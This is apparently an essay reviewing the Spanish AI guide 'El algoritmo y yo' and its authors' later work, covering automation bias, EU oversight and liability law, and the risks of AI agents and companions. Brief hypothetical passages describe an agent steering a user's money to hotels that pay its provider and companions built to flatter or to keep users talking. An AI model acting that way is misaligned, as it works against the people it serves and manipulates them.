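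An employee may know the job well and still have little power to overrule a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort. In a workplace, the employer largely decides how much effort a correction takes, for example by requiring a written justification or setting a target for cases per hour. *Stuck on Suggestions* found that time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors more severe. If a manager rewards speed and a clerk then approves a bad decision, it's hard to see why the clerk alone should bear the final responsibility.

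Recommendation 4 doesn't help people who have no chance to refuse an algorithm's suggestion. For example, when a bank uses an algorithm to turn down a loan, only the bank can choose whether to follow the output. The applicant needs a right to an explanation or an appeal.

### Oversight in the AI Act

European law puts much of the burden on organisations. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An employee who can't overrule the system without risking their job arguably lacks that authority.

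Article 14 requires makers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers in Pakistan studied 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors could choose to consult ChatGPT's advice on six cases. Those with access to correct advice scored 84.9%, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%.

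A human check can also make a good system worse. According to Medical Economics, a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that doctors working with AI did no better than medical AI alone. One likely reason is that people, especially experts, tend to override algorithms even after hearing that the algorithm is more accurate. So giving a human the last word by law won't necessarily lead to better decisions, though it does give the patient someone to question.

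The regulation that Salazar and Benjamins expected "soon" has been slow to take effect. Ferrer explains in *El Reglamento Europeo de Inteligencia Artificial entra en una nueva fase* that new transparency duties for chatbots, AI-generated content and certain biometric systems have applied since 2 August 2026. But the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, as The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Most everyday recommenders are not high-risk, so the human oversight duty in Article 14 won't cover them.

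### Who pays

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive deals more directly with the problem in the 2020 paper by making manufacturers pay for harm from a defective product even if they were not at fault. Recital 13, in the text on Lexaris, counts software, including AI systems, as a product for this purpose. The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date from 9 December.

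The directive also covers the car that learns something dangerous on the road. When judges decide whether a product is defective, they have to consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after it is sold. A manufacturer therefore can't escape liability just by showing that the car worked when it left the factory. The manufacturer may still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which could matter a great deal for systems whose behaviour surprises even their developers.

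Victims normally have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. This is difficult for someone who can't inspect the software, so the directive, as EUbusiness explains, eases the burden of proof when a case is too technically or scientifically complex. A patient could claim against the maker of a faulty diagnostic tool even if a doctor made the final decision, because another person's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes, although the victim's own mistake can.

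The directive has large gaps. One wrong diagnosis doesn't prove a defect, since even a good tool makes some errors. The rules cover injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss, so they wouldn't help the rejected loan applicant. Member states also have to write the directive into national law. *Fundación CEFI apuesta por implantar la exoneración de responsabilidad* (2026), a Europa Press headline dated 30 November, suggests that Spain had not yet done so. Until it does, a Spanish victim can't simply rely on the directive against a private company.

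### The authors' best reply

Salazar and Benjamins could answer that responsibility isn't a fixed amount, so giving some to the user doesn't take any from the maker. A driver who ignores a warning light is responsible for driving on, and the manufacturer is still responsible for the brakes. The book allows for both kinds of responsibility. The Friday chapter has separate sections on what consumers and companies should do, the Thursday chapter discusses regulation, and in recommendation 6 they question the people who build AI. In his guest essay, José Ignacio Latorre also wants the law to provide for accidents involving driverless cars.

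This is a good reply if *responsabilidad* means answering for one's own choice. A doctor who accepts a doubtful diagnosis without checking it has done something wrong, whatever the manufacturer owes. The reply works less well for the legal meaning, and the words "final" and "always" may lead readers to think that the person at the end of the chain carries most of the blame. Salazar and Benjamins could have avoided this by saying that people are responsible for a decision to the extent that they could understand and change it. By that standard, someone choosing a film has nearly all the responsibility, while a patient given a persuasive but wrong diagnosis has very little.

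## How was the book received, and does its advice hold for AI that acts on its own?

Independent reviews of *El algoritmo y yo* are hard to find, and most of the readily available material comes from people with a stake in the book. In 2023, for example, Salazar's author note in Bifurcaciones' *Inteligencia artificial*, an issue of a Spanish magazine, listed it first among her latest works. UC3M, Gonzalo Génova's university, has a catalogue entry for his guest essay, but the entry doesn't show what readers thought of it.

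The lack of reviews is weak evidence of how the book was received, since people can buy and enjoy a popular guide that no critic mentions. Sales, library holdings, reader ratings and academic citations would reveal more about who used it. In the closing pages, which Anaya Multimedia includes in its extract, Salazar and Benjamins promise readers further recommendations on a LinkedIn page named after the book.

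A later book of Salazar's did get a review. She and Tamara Vázquez edited a 2023 collection on AI, journalism and democracy, with 16 chapters and contributions from 20 other experts. Jiménez Rodríguez (2024), in *Inteligencia Artificial, periodismo y democracia*, reviewed it for the academic journal *Communication & Society*. He praised it for its rich bibliographies and for making a growing field understandable. But the review is weak evidence of how outsiders see the pair's work, because he works at CEU San Pablo, Salazar's own university, most of his two pages are summary, and Benjamins wrote the collection's prologue. The journal's interest is understandable, since a collection of studies on journalism suits it better than a household guide would.

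Jiménez Rodríguez's one reservation is that AI changes so fast that a single update can make any study obsolete, though he expects the ethical ideas to last. The same reservation applies equally to *El algoritmo y yo*.

### Five cars

The 2021 book's claim about the energy use of AI needs care regardless of its age. In the Saturday chapter, Salazar and Benjamins write that a 2019 study from the University of Massachusetts Amherst found that a complex language algorithm uses as much energy as five cars over their lifetimes. They don't say whether this covers training the algorithm once, the earlier experiments, or people's use of it afterwards.

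They also treat energy use and carbon emissions as the same thing when they call for ways to measure the carbon footprint of algorithms, "that is, their energy consumption". But two data centres can use the same amount of electricity and have very different emissions if one runs on wind power and the other on coal. Anyone who wants to repeat the comparison should first check whether the researchers in the original study measured energy use or emissions, and for which stage of the work.

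The difference between training a model and using it matters a great deal to an ordinary user. Suppose that training a model once took as much energy as driving five cars for 200,000 kilometres each, and that a million people then used the model. Each person's share of the training energy would equal one kilometre of driving. Answering their questions would take additional energy, which could exceed that share if they used the model heavily.

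Salazar and Benjamins add that, by some estimates, information and communication technology will account for 20% of the world's energy use in 2030. Software would account for only part of this, and AI for only part of that, so the figure is a poor guide to AI's energy use. Their proposals are more useful than their figures. They want a "green" programming manual, a campaign to make developers and companies take notice, and a catalogue of algorithms with the average footprint of each for typical uses, which would give readers a much more useful figure than the one about cars.

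### When the action comes first

Recommendation 4, that an algorithm's suggestion is only an option, assumes that a person decides what to do with the suggestion before anything happens. An AI agent can change that order because it carries out tasks for a person as well as answering or recommending. The person gives it a goal and some permissions, the agent chooses and acts, and the person may find out later.

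Salazar takes up this change in *Ya están aquí* ("They Are Already Here"), which Ariel published on 18 November 2026. Ariel's description begins with a reader who wakes up to find that an AI has reorganised their diary, answered messages and prepared decisions in their name. According to Ariel, companies and governments already use such "universal AI assistants", and everyone will soon have access to them.

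The old advice that the final decision belongs to the person helps with some of the three tasks in that scene more than others. A decision the AI prepares is still a recommendation, which the person can accept or reject as in 2021. Reorganising a diary is an action, but the diary's owner can usually move an appointment back if they notice in time. The advice is not much use once a colleague has read a message, because nobody can take it back.

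The book makes an exception for people who consciously let themselves be carried along. Someone who switches on an agent could claim that exception only in part, because they know they have allowed it to answer their email but don't know what it will write to, say, their landlord.

The sixth recommendation, to ask "Should I?", works better for agents. A person who gives an agent access to their bank account is doing on a small scale what an organisation does when it introduces AI. They have to ask the question before the agent starts.

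Some of this was already in the 2021 book. Its Monday chapter includes the headings "You know me better than I do" and "A personalised agent, at our service". Ariel's description of the new book raises nearly the same issue, how to live with intelligences that might know us better than we know ourselves. The permission to act is the main new element. Ariel also lists the risk of dependence, artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across the board), and the technological singularity, a hypothetical point after which technology would advance beyond human control.

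### What to delegate

Ariel promises that the new book will help readers understand what they can delegate and what they should protect. One way to decide what to delegate is to compare the time it takes to check an action with the time it takes to fix a mistake. Suppose a check takes 30 seconds, the agent gets a share *p* of its actions wrong, and the person catches a share *q* of those errors. If a mistake takes *h* seconds to fix, checking saves time on average when *pqh* is greater than 30. The table gives the repair time above which checking saves time, for some invented error rates.

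| Actions the agent gets wrong | If the person catches every error | If the person catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 1 in 100 | 50 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 hours 20 minutes | 16 hours 40 minutes |

If an agent is wrong once in a hundred times, it makes little sense to approve every change it makes to a diary, but it is worth reading a message to a client before the agent sends it if a bad one would take a day to put right.

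The right-hand column matters because people often miss a machine's errors, as the melanoma experiment showed. This is a reason to check less when mistakes are small, accepting the occasional nuisance, and not to rely on checking at all when they are large. A person who might approve a fraudulent payment without reading it is better off with an agent that can't make payments or has a low spending limit. Some harm also can't be repaired, such as a secret sent to the wrong person.

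The advice to share only what one can share "comfortably" also gets harder to follow. A film recommender needs little more than a viewing history, but an assistant that answers email has to read the messages, including those friends and relatives wrote in confidence. Those people never chose to share anything with the assistant's provider.

The provider's ownership of the algorithm also matters more when AI acts on its own. A film service that favours its own productions may waste a viewer's evening, but an agent that favours hotels that pay its provider spends the user's money on them.

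### Who has to think ahead

Benjamins had moved closer to this problem by 2023. In his article for Bifurcaciones, he called for some "Dutch sobriety" about ChatGPT. He argued that the consequences of generative AI depend on the people and organisations that apply it, and that people, not the technology, cause the harm. He based this partly on the claim that such models only predict words and can't reason or understand cause and effect. That claim is harder to defend now that models can carry out long technical tasks, but his conclusion doesn't depend on it.

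Agents make the conclusion harder to apply. An agent following a reasonable instruction can do harm that nobody intended, in a situation nobody foresaw. People still chose to build it, sell it and switch it on, so Benjamins is right if he means these earlier choices. His remedy fits them well. He wanted organisations to answer a set of questions before using a system, to estimate how it might harm people, society or the planet. This is better advice about agents than recommendation 4, because it applies before the agent acts.

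Organisations may find this advice hard to follow. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Idoia Salazar*, Salazar disagreed that organisations were expanding their risk management enough to deal with AI. She said most were still at an early stage, and blamed a lack of accepted standards, a shortage of people who know both AI and risk management, and a tendency to underestimate the risks. If companies with risk departments struggle with this, a private individual with an assistant on their phone can hardly be expected to do better. Her answer is therefore a good argument against leaving the final responsibility with the user.

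More human oversight is the usual answer to concerns about AI that acts on its own. Sales (2023) questioned six Spanish specialists, including Salazar, for *Expertos españoles abordan los retos éticos, de seguridad*. They stressed the need for human oversight and expected AI to keep advancing exponentially. That advance would make oversight harder, because as agents do more, a person can review a smaller share of their actions. Oversight then has to rely more on limits set in advance and on the ability to stop or undo an action.

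### A friend that calculates

In his essay "Shared intelligence", José Ignacio Latorre forecasts that an algorithm will be our best friend. He writes that the algorithms that help purify tap water and control traffic are a small part of what is coming, and that the radical change will be in our emotional relationships. He predicts that old age will be less lonely and that children will have an artificial teacher with infinite patience.

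Latorre writes that governments, corporations and unscrupulous people will routinely commit abuses unless the law sets limits. Still, he thinks it naive to resist living with machines, because nobody wants an operation without anaesthetic or a 100-kilometre walk to visit a relative. These comparisons show that people accept useful machines. They are less convincing about friendship, because a train helps someone visit a relative, while a friendly artificial voice might replace the visit.

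Salazar now sounds much less enthusiastic about AI friends. *Idoia Salazar, directora del Observatorio de la IA* (Baena, 2026), an interview with her, was published on 4 December under the quotation "No AI loves you; it only calculates you". According to the summary, she says models can simulate empathy and affection, but people shouldn't mistake their responses for emotions.

She and Latorre could both be right. People may turn to algorithms for friendship, as he predicts, even if the algorithms feel nothing, as she says. A widower may still feel less lonely after talking to one. They disagree about what "friend" means. If a friend has to care about you, Latorre's algorithm only imitates one, however much it comforts you.

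"It only calculates" also leaves out the purpose of the calculation. A provider could design a companion to improve its user's life or to keep the user talking as long as possible. Latorre assumes the first when he writes of "benevolently programmed" machines. Salazar's warning is still useful, because people who know the affection is simulated have more reason to ask who designed it and why.

Salazar's view has been fairly steady. In the 2023 issue of Bifurcaciones, she wrote that AI had no feelings or emotions, at least for now, though people could increasingly simulate them. She found it hard to predict whether machines would ever have real ones. Her 2026 statement was blunter and left out that doubt. Her main example in 2023 was Akihiko Kondo, a Japanese man who spent more than €17,000 on a wedding to the virtual character Miku and received a certificate from the character's owner. Salazar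 described Miku as someone who listens and never lets you down, and reported that the developers saw her as an escape to a world without disagreements.

This is close to the pampering that Latorre predicts, and the problem with it is that a friend who never disagrees is no help to someone about to make a serious mistake. The problem grows if the companion is also an agent. Someone who feels that their assistant is fond of them may be less likely to check what it buys, signs or sends, although neither Salazar nor Latorre makes this argument in these pieces.

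### Agreeing on values first

In 2021, Salazar and Benjamins left the final decision to each reader. Salazar's observatory, OdiseIA, now gives society as a whole a larger role. On 5 October 2026, it launched a movement called OdiseIA4Human (OdiseIA, 2026). It argues that people should agree on which values to protect, what limits to set and what future to build before they ask technology to align with their values. OdiseIA calls this "human–human alignment".

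The idea continues the fifth recommendation, that people have to guide algorithms if they want to avoid a dystopia. It also fills a gap in the 2021 advice, because a single reader can't decide how other people's agents should behave. For example, if one person's agent negotiates rent with another's, both sides need common rules about lying.

Full agreement on values is a lot to ask, though, and companies won't stop selling agents while people try to reach it. OdiseIA plans a report on work, a competition to imagine new professions, a summit in February 2027 and an international community. These could start a conversation, but none provides a way to settle disputes. It would be more realistic to agree on a few limits that people with very different values could accept, such as a ban on agents borrowing money without their user's approval.

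OdiseIA also assumes that using AI "is no longer an option", meaning that people can't avoid it. This is hard to reconcile with the first recommendation of 2021, that not everything has to involve AI. Salazar went further in September, if the headline of her interview is a fair summary. *Idoia Salazar (OdiseIA): La humanidad desaparecerá, pero si no aprovecha la IA* (Casado, 2026) reports her view that the world can't deal with climate change or health crises without the best technologies. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow that humanity will disappear without AI, or that any particular person needs an agent for tasks such as answering email.
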